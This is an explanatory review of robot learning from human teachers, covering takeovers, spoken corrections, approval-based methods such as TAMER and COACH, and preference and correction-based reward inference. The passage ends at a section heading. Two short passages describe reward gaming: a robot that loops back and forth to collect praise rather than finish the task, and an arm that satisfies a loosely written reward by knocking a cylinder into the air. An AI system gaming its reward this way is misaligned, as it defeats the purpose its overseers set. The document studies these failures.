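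For espresso, the robot made 414 attempts alone and 429 with corrections. It then made more than twice as many successful drinks an hour as it did with a model trained for the task on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. Gains were similar for mixed laundry, where the test used button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The final success rate was above 90 per cent for every task except mixed laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

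It is hard to tell how much of this is due to takeovers. The robot folded T-shirts and shorts 50 per cent faster after two rounds of practice without takeovers. In another test, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this required no takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test.

Amin and colleagues see takeovers as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts do it inconsistently and can't easily make a robot faster this way. The operators found it hard to correct the robot once it folded shirts almost as quickly as they did.

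### Correcting a robot by talking to it

A takeover requires a 3D mouse or a second pair of arms, and some practice. Most people would find it easier to say what is wrong. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a two-armed robot that can learn from such remarks. Based on the scene, its high-level policy picks a phrase, such as "pick up the sponge", about every 4 seconds. Its low-level policy turns the phrase and the camera images into movements.

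Suppose the gripper comes down to the right of the sponge. The person says "stop" and then "move a little left". Their phrase temporarily replaces the one from the high-level policy, and the low-level policy moves the gripper left. The system stores the phrase with the camera images, including those from the 2 seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on the original data and the new examples. The next time the gripper is too far to the right, the high-level policy may pick "move a little left" without help. The procedure is essentially HG-DAgger, except that the corrected actions are phrases.

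The low-level policy doesn't change, so it must already be able to carry out the phrase. To prepare it, operators said aloud what they were about to do before each movement they teleoperated. Packing a bag alone produced 1,200 different phrases. The operators pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction, so the researchers could cut out the mistake that preceded each correction.

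Shi and colleagues had the robot pack a plastic bag, mix nuts and sweets, and wipe sticky sweets off a plate. They report that live corrections raised success from 15 to 50 per cent, and that after retraining the robot reached 45 per cent by itself. In their conclusion, they give a smaller gain of 20 per cent across the three tasks. With only 20 attempts per test, none of these figures is precise. The people giving the corrections had no background in robotics or computer science, which is encouraging for home use, but they had practised by recording the demonstrations.

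Spoken corrections cannot fix a movement the robot is unable to make. Even with a person correcting it throughout, the robot failed about half the time in the main result, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on a better low-level policy. An earlier system, OLAF, addresses this by converting spoken corrections into better movements afterwards and retraining on those, but it does not respond to the corrections immediately.

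π∗0.6 also generates a short text for its next step, such as picking up the coffee cup, before it generates the movement. A spoken phrase could presumably replace that text. Amin and colleagues, however, had their operators correct it by remote control.

### Late and unnecessary corrections

A cup that slips out of a gripper at table height hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a teacher has to act before it slips. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever people can't recognise danger and react quickly. Late takeovers also make worse data. If the teacher steps in once the cup is already tilting, the recording shows how to rescue it but not how to keep it level. Storing the previous 2 seconds, as Shi and colleagues do, partly makes up for this. That would not work for a takeover, because the person's hand movements fit only the moment when they made them.

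Teachers also step in when nothing is wrong, because they misjudge what the robot is about to do or would simply do it differently. HG-DAgger and π∗0.6 treat such a takeover as a good example like any other. HIL-SERL can learn to ignore it if it only slows the task down, but then it may also ignore a wish that has no effect on success. An owner who keeps steering cups away from the edge of the worktop is teaching something that a classifier for "cup in sink" cannot detect. (Other methods try to infer such wishes, even from a light push on the arm.)

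Teachers also can't see what a robot has learned. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a gap between what the robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined 20 studies and found that teachers judge robots mostly by their visible behaviour. In some of these studies, people exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help robots that were following a script and learning nothing.

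Many systems retrain only after a session, so an owner who corrects a home robot's grip on three cups in one evening may see the same bad grip on the fourth. Dallas and colleagues argue that human teachers expect a learner to change during the lesson. An owner who doesn't know about the delay could reasonably conclude that the corrections are useless and stop giving them, just when the robot has enough examples to improve. A message that the robot will practise overnight would probably help.

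The operator's attention is also limited. In a HIL-SERL session, the operator takes over often at first and hardly at all by the end, perhaps two hours later. By then the operator is doing the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge found people do badly.

### One person and many robots

Supervision would be much cheaper if one person could look after ten robots, and a teleoperation centre like the one Encord plans would make more sense that way. Suppose each robot needs help 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. While the supervisor is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs help is

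1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. A robot stuck in front of a cupboard can wait its turn, but one with a tilting cup cannot.

Nobody can watch ten robots closely enough to catch a tilting cup, so the robots have to signal when they need help. Kelly and colleagues developed a way to decide when a robot should do this. They trained several networks on the same driving data and measured how much their outputs differed, since the outputs tend to differ more in situations that the data covers poorly. They recorded this difference each time the human driver took over, and averaged the last quarter of the recorded values to get a danger threshold. In simulation, cars that started below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it.

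*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) applies a similar idea to situations where human attention is limited. The robot asks for help based on how new and how risky a situation is. If it asks early enough, the supervisor has time to finish with another robot first.

Disagreement between networks cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If every demonstrator picked up empty cups by the rim, the networks will all predict the same grip for a full cup. With no disagreement to trigger an alert, the supervisor will be watching another robot when the cup tilts.

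## Learning from approval and disapproval

Judging a robot is easier than taking over from it, which requires a person to be able to do the task with the robot's arms. Someone who can't steer a robot's fingers around a wine glass can still see that the glass is slipping and say "no". Roboticists call this signal evaluative feedback. It can be a spoken word, a button press or the position of a slider, and software turns it into a number, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad".

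Feedback recorded as a number is hard to interpret. An owner who says "good" as the robot lifts a plate may be rating the lift, noting that it went better than yesterday, encouraging the robot, or hinting that it should continue towards the sink. The algorithm has to assume one of these meanings, and people rarely say which they intend.

### Praise in a simulated kitchen

The simplest assumption is that the number is a reward, which the robot can use directly in reinforcement learning. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined whether people's feedback suits a robot that learns this way. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven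 actions available in each.

Participants sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about. The researchers told them that they could give Sophie feedback on its behavior but not instructions. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much future reward each action will bring.

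All but one of the participants managed to teach the task, but they did not use the rewards as Q-learning assumes. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most people praised more than they criticised even in the first quarter of training, so Sophie's improvement does not fully explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Participants may also have given up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

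People also rewarded actions the robot had not taken yet. Fifteen of the 18 praised the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, presumably to mean "pick this up next". Q-learning credits the praise to whatever the robot has just done, so if Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, the robot would learn that putting them back is a good idea.

In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) therefore let teachers guide the robot's next action separately from giving rewards. In a new user study, the robot learned significantly better on several measures with this guidance. Hints can help by leaving the robot fewer actions to try. If one of five actions is right, a robot that picks at random each time needs five tries on average, but only two if a hint narrows the choice to two actions.

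Teachers can also be given a separate channel for encouragement. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article *Teachable robots*, describes a reward addressed to the robot itself instead of to its actions. When teachers had this option, they used the ordinary reward less often to cheer the robot on, so those rewards came closer to matching the algorithm's assumptions.

### Going in circles for praise

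Treating praise as reward can also lead a robot to avoid finishing a task. Suppose a robot is three steps from the sink with a plate. Its owner says "good" after every step forwards, worth 1 point, and says nothing when it steps back. Each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. By walking straight to the sink, the robot earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and the task is over. If it keeps stepping forwards and back, it earns

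1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26

so an algorithm that maximises reward will keep the plate out of the sink. The owner could prevent this by making the last step worth more than 4.74 points, but nobody standing in a kitchen would think to do so. Scolding the robot for stepping back would also work if the owner did it often enough, but Sophie's teachers preferred praise.

These loops occur in practice. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite earlier research in which treating feedback as reward often produced them. They conclude that "good" is better understood as a comment on the robot's action than as a reward for it.

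### Predicting the teacher's approval

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced, avoids the loops by not adding rewards up. It trains a model Ĥ(s, a) to predict how much the teacher will approve of action a in state s. The robot then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

The robot carrying the plate predicts an approval of 1 for a step forwards and 0 for a step back, so it always steps forwards, regardless of how much praise it could receive later. Knox and Stone can ignore future approval because the teacher has already considered what each action will lead to. For example, a person who sees a robot put a glass on the edge of the worktop says "no" without waiting for it to fall.

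After each signal, the software compares the teacher's number with its prediction and moves the prediction towards that number. If the teacher gives no signal, the software leaves the prediction alone, because the teacher may be content or may have left the room. The robot doesn't need to try random actions, because if the teacher keeps disapproving of the action with the highest prediction, that prediction drops below another action's and the robot tries the other action instead. This works as long as the teacher knows which actions are good. The robot may never try a method of stacking plates that the teacher hasn't considered.

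People react late, so the software also has to work out which action a signal refers to. Knox and Stone spread each signal over the recent past. In one of their tests, the robot chose a new action every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that the teacher was reacting to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If someone presses "good" just as an action ends, the credit divides like this:

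| Action | When it happened | Overlap with the window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 seconds before the press | None | 0% |
| One before | 0.15 to 0.30 seconds before | 0.10 of 0.40 seconds | 25% |
| Two before | 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before | 0.15 of 0.40 seconds | 37.5% |
| Three before | 0.45 to 0.60 seconds before | 0.15 of 0.40 seconds | 37.5% |

Suppose the press is worth 1 and the model had predicted 0.2 for each of these actions, which is 0.8 too low. If the model stores a separate number for each action and corrects a tenth of the error at a time, the three earlier predictions rise by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. One press changes the predictions only slightly and gives some credit to actions the teacher did not mean to reward. Over many presses, the actions the teacher likes should receive the most credit.

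Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks, and at least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Nine people taught it to play Tetris, a game of clearing lines by fitting falling blocks together. After each trainer had done two practice runs, TAMER cleared about 66 lines in its third game. The strongest program that learned by trial and error eventually cleared 586,103 lines a game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make TAMER play any better.

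In the other task, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it could climb out of a valley. Over 20 attempts, TAMER needed less total driving time than either of two tuned versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. Both results suggest that approval is good for getting a robot to a reasonable standard quickly. Trial and error with a well-defined reward is better for reaching the highest possible standard, if someone can write that reward.

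The method also works on physical robots. In MIT's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*, a person used TAMER to teach the social robot Nexi when to turn, go forward or stay still, depending on the distance and angle of a marker. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced Knox and Stone's simple model of the teacher with a deep neural network, which could handle much more complicated inputs.

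### Better than usual

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same score however well the robot usually performs. But parents and dog trainers praise a child or a puppy for a clumsy first attempt, then stop once the clumsy version has become a habit. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge machines this way too.

In one experiment, people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a lawn. They rated every step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the lawn, others an "alright" dog that took a detour around it, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that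 round an average score of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

So people gave the same step a different score depending on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers like these. It interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

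A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is how well things will go after action a, and V(s) is how well they go if the robot does what it usually does. Suppose a robot can hold a wine glass by the rim, by the bowl or with a second hand underneath, and that these grips are worth 2, 5 and 8 points. While the robot nearly always holds the rim, gripping the bowl has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3, so it earns praise. When the robot grips the bowl half the time and the rim half the time, its usual result is 3.5, and the advantage falls to 1.5. Once it nearly always uses two hands, gripping the bowl has an advantage of 5 − 8 = −3, and the teacher disapproves.

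COACH doesn't predict the feedback. It uses each signal f to change the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which to shift the policy's weights θ to make action a more likely. Dividing by the action's current probability compensates for the robot getting more feedback on actions it takes more often. Praise makes an action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

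The two algorithms can respond to the same praise in opposite ways. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forwards when it saw a cylinder. They used many quick presses to teach it to stay. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, and they rewarded it with one press. Under TAMER, the robot then drove forwards.

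Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Say the quick presses had added up to a predicted approval of 5 for staying, and moving forwards had a prediction of 4. TAMER takes the single press as evidence that staying is worth only 1. If it corrects 30 per cent of the error, the prediction for staying becomes

5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8

which is below 4, so the robot moves. A teacher who casually approves of something the robot already does well can therefore make it stop doing it. Under COACH, the same press makes staying more likely, because any positive number does.

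MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to teach the TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following the ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so COACH applied feedback to earlier actions as well, with less weight for older ones. For ordinary praise, an action from one second earlier kept about 21 per cent of the weight. For a stronger reward worth 4, an action from a minute earlier kept about 83 per cent. The stronger reward let the trainer use a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave the strong reward for the entire trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons.

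The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because one of the researchers did all the training and used methods that COACH was designed to exploit. The dog experiment also fits COACH less well than it first appears. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of about zero, yet participants punished it. They seem to have judged the dog against both its past behaviour and the route they wanted.

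MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, provided the feedback matches the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined feedback given as a reward, as a verdict on whether the action was right, and as an advantage. COACH could behave suboptimally with all three, so they proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for each.

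A second extension removed the need for hand-built image features, like those MacGlashan and colleagues had given the TurtleBot for the ball and the cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes Deep COACH, which learned behaviours in the video game Minecraft from raw pixels and human feedback alone.

### What people would do without a slider

Every experiment so far gave people a slider or buttons and studied how they used them. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked what people would do without those limits. They recruited 34 participants online and showed each one six short videos of simulated robots learning by trial and error. Three videos showed a cleaning robot learning to reach dirt without hitting vases, and three showed an arm learning to push a box of medication towards a patient. The videos covered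 the early, middle and late parts of training. After each one, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn the task better, which produced 204 responses.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted the responses into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, which give their TOSS framework its name. A trigger is what prompts the teacher to act. Participants distinguished between lasting problems and one-off slips, and between good and bad behaviour. Some judged the robot against its earlier attempts and noted that its aim had improved, while others judged it against the task and complained that it did not even touch the box. COACH models only the first kind of judgement and TAMER is better suited to the second, which suggests that a home robot will need to handle both.

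The changes people wanted were also too varied for a single score to express. Some participants wanted the robot to move more smoothly or precisely, and others wanted it to reach a particular goal or avoid breaking things. A third group wanted it to have information, such as where the vases stood. The cleaning robot used a form of Q-learning that stored a number for each action in each position, so it could not use a map that someone gave it.

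Approval and disapproval were only one of five signals that participants came up with. The others were suggesting a correction, demonstrating the task, giving information and deliberately holding back. Participants' strategies varied more widely. Many wanted to coach the robot step by step, but some would have added sensors or a better gripper, and others would have made the task easier by removing some of the vases. Some would have left the robot to work things out for itself, and others were satisfied and saw nothing left to teach.

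Participants could only watch. Hilpert and colleagues see this as an advantage, because in a live lesson people adapt to the robot's flaws and may abandon the approach they prefer. But it also meant that participants did not have to carry out their suggestions and never saw them fail. Proposing a new sensor in a questionnaire is easy, but the owner of a real robot would probably go back to saying "no".

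Participants had first read an introduction to how people teach robots, which also slightly weakens the finding that they thought of familiar signals such as feedback and demonstration without prompting. One researcher did the main sorting of the responses, although colleagues reviewed it over 30 hours and 26 people checked the framework in a workshop. With 34 participants, the study can show a range of things that teachers may want to do, but not how common each one is. Hilpert and colleagues call it an exploratory first look.

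### What teachers believe about the robot

A teacher's feedback depends on how they think the robot learns. Sophie's teachers had to work out for themselves how Sophie learned. Q-learning adjusted Sophie's estimates continually, but the effect mostly became visible when Sophie started a new attempt after a failure. Many participants said the robot learned in stages, with long stretches of fairly random behaviour and then a sudden improvement.

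That was a good description of Q-learning, but people needed time to arrive at it. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate climbed over the first three quarters of training as they noticed that their feedback had an effect. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so they gave the most feedback when it was less useful. Participants also tried rewarding particular objects, but gave up when they noticed that it made no difference. The software treated a reward for the bowl exactly like a reward for the whole kitchen.

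Hilpert and colleagues cite 2025 work by Richter, Wersing and Vollmer that quantified this mismatch between teachers' beliefs and how the robot learns. Hilpert and colleagues trace such mismatches to intentions that the robot's learning process does not support, as with the cleaning robot that could not store a map.

Dallas and colleagues propose a scale for how closely in time a robot's learning follows the teaching. Robots at the bottom do not learn from the interaction. Robots at the next level learn once, after the session has ended, and those above them learn several times during it, for instance after each part of a task. Robots at the top learn continuously. Researchers place each system on the scale twice, according to when the robot's model changes and when the teacher first sees a sign of a change. A large difference between the two positions indicates that the teacher misunderstands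 the robot's learning.

None of the 20 studies that Dallas and colleagues examined involved a robot that learned continuously from its teacher and in no other way. The study that most appeared to include such a robot used a scripted one whose gaze made it seem to be learning. Dallas and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and drew the 20 studies from one paper's reference list, so their scale is probably more reliable than any pattern they found with it.

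### How a robot can get better lessons

A robot can make its teacher's job easier by showing what it is about to do. *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the research from the MIT Media Lab, gives the example of a robot that looks towards the object it intends to use next. If the robot, Sophie, looks at the eggs when the recipe calls for flour, the teacher can object before anything goes wrong. MacQuarrie adds that gaze can reveal uncertainty. A robot that looks back and forth between the eggs and the flour in effect signals that it needs help.

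The software must still distinguish a "no" to the glance from a "no" to the last action. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* solves this by giving the teacher four buttons instead of two. The teacher uses one pair to judge what the robot has done and the other to judge what it appears to intend. TAMER learns from both pairs in the same way. Separate buttons would have suited Sophie's teachers, who had only one slider for both purposes.

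Criticism also works better if the robot visibly responds to it. Thomaz and colleagues suspected that people stopped criticising Sophie because it seemed to ignore them, so they proposed that Sophie undo its last action when it received a negative reward. If the teacher disapproves when Sophie picks up the eggs, it puts them down again. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal developed the idea that praise and criticism call for different responses. A home robot cannot undo some actions, such as breaking an egg.

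Showing teachers what the robot has learned can also help. In one study examined by Dallas and colleagues, teachers who could not see the robot's knowledge change gave it unnecessary demonstrations. When the robot gave them feedback, they found teaching less mentally demanding and the robot learned faster. In another study, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations. Its teachers then put more effort into varying their examples, and the robot performed better.

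A robot's questions can also direct its teacher's attention to what it still needs to learn. Dallas and colleagues describe a system that learned from demonstrations alone. A later version, which also asked people which behaviours they preferred, performed better and left its users more satisfied. Across several systems that learned while people gave them feedback, Dallas and colleagues found that the timing of feedback affected progress more than the amount. They report the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to say how much an owner would gain.

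But answering questions takes effort. A home robot that asked about every fork would soon demand more effort than it saved, and would take over a lesson that the owner might prefer to lead. Hiding the learning process spares the owner this effort but leaves them knowing less about what the robot has understood. The robot could limit its questions, much as ThriftyDAgger limits requests for help, and save them for moments such as putting a crystal glass in the dishwasher for the first time.

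A robot with a camera could also learn from people's facial expressions. This would take even less effort from them, since an owner can frown before thinking of a word or finding a button. Engineers could film people watching a robot whose successes and failures are already known, and train a model to tell from their faces whether the robot succeeded or failed. TAMER or COACH could then use the model's output in place of a button press.

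Faces are an ambiguous signal, though. An owner may smile because the robot has dropped a fork, or frown at something on the television. Someone who is tired or ill may show little expression, and people who share a home may react differently to the same behaviour. A button press is at least a deliberate message to the robot. It would be safer for the robot to respond to a frown with a question, such as "Did I do that wrong?", than to change its behaviour whenever somebody in the room looked unhappy. Reading faces would also mean keeping a camera on people during their meals, when they may not be thinking about the robot.

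## Working out what a person wants from choices and corrections

A teacher clearing the table steers a full glass in a wide arc around an open laptop. A robot that has only learned to copy the movement may make the same arc tomorrow, when the laptop is at the other end of the table. If it had worked out that the teacher wants to keep drinks away from the laptop, it could find a suitable path on any table. Roboticists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with what a person does and searches for a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour) that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

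The reward function is usually a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the robot's path through the whole task. Each feature φ is a number that describes the path, such as speed, distance from people or risk of a spill. A weight w is positive for something the person wants and negative for something they want to avoid, and its size reflects how much they care. Engineers choose the features in advance, and the robot estimates the weights.

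Engineers who write the whole formula themselves can easily leave loopholes. Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) describes how the roboticist Erdem Bıyık tried to program an arm to hold a cylinder in the air. He required the hand to be closed, the cylinder to be above a certain height and the hand to be at the same height. The robot rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upwards and made a fist next to it in mid-air. A more careful formula would prevent this, but the engineer still wouldn't know how long a particular owner is willing to wait for their soup.

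### How much one choice reveals

One way to find out is to show the owner two paths and ask which is better. People sometimes pick the path they like less, because they are distracted or because the two are almost equally good. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, therefore treat choices as partly random. In their model, which psychologists also use, the probability that a person prefers path A to path B is

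P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent with a lead of 1 point, and 95 per cent with a lead of 3 points.

Take a robot that can carry soup to the table by a slow path or a fast one. Its owner may be careful or hurried, and at first the robot treats these as equally likely. For a careful owner the slow path scores 2 points higher, so such a person would choose it 88 per cent of the time. For a hurried owner it scores 1 point lower, and the probability is 27 per cent. If the owner chooses the slow path, the probability that they are careful becomes

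(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77

A second choice of the slow path raises the probability that the owner is careful from 77 to 91 per cent. If the owner then picks the fast path, the probability drops to 64 per cent, lower than after the first choice. A careful owner would pick the fast path only 12 per cent of the time, so that choice is stronger evidence than either of the slow ones. A real robot does the same calculation for a large sample of possible weights instead of two types of owner.

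Demonstrations fit into the same framework. The better a demonstrated path scores under a set of weights, the more likely those weights become. But people steer robot arms badly, so Bıyık and colleagues count each unit of reward only a fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a choice. Even a skilled demonstration can misrepresent what a person wants. The researchers cite work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

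### Questions worth asking

The answer to a question with two options provides at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a coin toss. A robot that asks at random would need a great many answers, so it has to choose its questions. Bıyık and colleagues measure the value of a question as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. For the robot with the soup, before it has asked anything, the calculation gives these values:

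| Question | Robot's uncertainty about the answer | Person's uncertainty, on average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical paths | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| The slow path or the fast one | 0.98 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Two paths on which careful and hurried owners always disagree | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.00 bit |

An earlier method chose questions based only on the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical paths are an optimal question by this measure, since the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. In practice, the method tended to offer nearly identical pairs. For example, a car using such a method might ask whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

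To compare the methods, Bıyık and colleagues asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people about a physical arm. For each robot, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method. Participants found the new method's questions easier for all three robots. For the car and the tossing robot, they were also significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart.

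In the 2019 tests that Stanford University described, people complained that some choices seemed identical and others seemed irrelevant to the task. A question that seems irrelevant to a person can still be useful to the robot. The owner knows that the height of the robot's elbow doesn't matter, but a robot that has elbow height among its features has to learn this. The robot could help by naming the difference it is asking about, as one participant in the study by Bıyık and colleagues suggested.

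The robot can also offer "about equal" as an answer, which reduced the number of wrong answers from simulated users. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop asking when the burden of answering even the best question outweighs what the robot can expect to learn. To apply this rule, someone has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the person's time.

### Demonstrations first, then questions

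Demonstrations carry more information than single choices but are less precise, so it makes sense to use both. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) introduced DemPref, a method in which the robot roughly estimates the reward weights from demonstrations and then asks questions to refine the estimate. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that, in their model, this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because the robot can choose more informative questions after seeing a demonstration, while a demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes.

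In simulation, with one demonstration, the robot needed answers to 10 questions to reach an accuracy that otherwise took 30 answers for a car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for an arm. More demonstrations did not always help. With the arm, which is hard to steer well, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one.

Fifteen people then taught a physical arm to reach for a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers tested the arm with the objects in new positions. With demonstrations alone, it often did not reach for the goal. It had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block, which in one test stood closer than in training. Stanford University describes an arm that pointed straight up. About 80 per cent of the participants preferred how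 the robot behaved after the training that included questions.

Participants did not find the combined training easier, however, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The comparison also depends on how hard the arm was to control. Participants steered it from a keyboard, and several complained. People who could guide the arm by hand might have given better demonstrations, leaving less need for questions.

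### Learning from a push

A person who sees the robot carrying a mug too high can push the arm down without waiting for a question. Most robot arms give way when pushed but return to the planned path once released, so the person has to keep pushing. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed treating the push as evidence about the reward function. A person who pushes presumably thinks the robot's path is wrong, which means the reward weights behind it are wrong too.

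Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the full method. The software works out what the path would look like if the push changed the rest of it, and compares the features of that corrected path with those of the planned one. In its simplest form, the update is

new w = old w + α × (φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path))

where α sets how fast the robot learns. Say that all features run from 0 to 1, α is 0.5, and the push lowers the height of the path from 0.6 to 0.2. The weight on height then falls by 0.2, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

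The same push may also have increased the mug's tilt from 0 to 0.1. The weight on tilt then rises by 0.05, as if the person liked a tilted mug. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. It is hard to avoid on an arm with seven joints, where a push in one direction usually moves several of them. To reduce it, they change only the weight of the feature the person was most likely trying to correct, which here is height. But someone who wants the mug both lower and further from the edge may then have to push twice.

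In simulations, this quick update performed almost as well as a much slower calculation that accounted for all of the robot's uncertainty. Losey and colleagues ran two user studies on a physical arm that started with the wrong weights. Participants taught it the task by pushing it, and they preferred it to an arm that did not learn.

A takeover gives the robot examples of what to do in particular situations, whereas a push changes its estimate of what the person wants. That estimate also applies in other situations, so if someone pushes the arm closer to one table, the arm will also stay closer to the next.

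### What the moment of a correction adds

The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what a person wants. If a robot is carrying a block towards a row of holes and its supervisor stops it just as the block passes the red one, red was probably the right hole. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether a robot could use this information. They had recorded 120 people supervising an arm that inserted blocks into coloured holes, 64 times per person. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong colour. The data include 3,585 corrections. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths.

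For each possible target position, one model estimated how likely a person with that target in mind would have been to step in at that moment. A second estimated how well the target fitted where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. Combining the two located the target better than either did alone for corrections made before the last tenth of the path. When the researchers included later corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse. The timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the gripper, because people nearly always let go close to the target.

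Timing therefore helps the robot guess early what the person wants, so that it can start helping before the person has finished moving it. But many participants waited until the end to step in, when there was little left to guess. Participants also seem to have paid more attention to how the arm moved than to how far it still had to go, since the model predicted corrections better when the researchers removed the distance to the target from its inputs. In an earlier analysis of this experiment, people stepped in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, and sometimes stepped in when it didn't need correcting.

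In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) turned 876 of the corrections into comparisons like those between the slow and fast paths. Two kinds of comparison worked best. The first assumes that at each point the corrected movement is better than the one the robot had planned. The second assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the correction, so each moment was a little better than the next. Wang trained a small neural network on each kind to score the robot's behaviour.

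The comparisons with the planned movement were best for locating the target. In the runs that Wang used to choose a design, their error was 0.07, where 0 is a perfect match, versus 0.16 for the comparisons from before the correction. The comparisons from before the correction were better for predicting how soon the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds versus 1.18. Using both kinds together worked well for both tasks, and about equally well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. No robot has yet used these scores to decide how to move.

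When Wang replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in locating the target rose from 0.07 to 1.57 for one kind of comparison and from 0.16 to 2.10 for the other. The weighted sum makes the calculations simple, but it described these people's judgements badly, which is awkward for the rest of the field. The features may partly explain the poor fit, since they covered little except how the arm moved and how far it had got.

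### When the robot lacks the right feature

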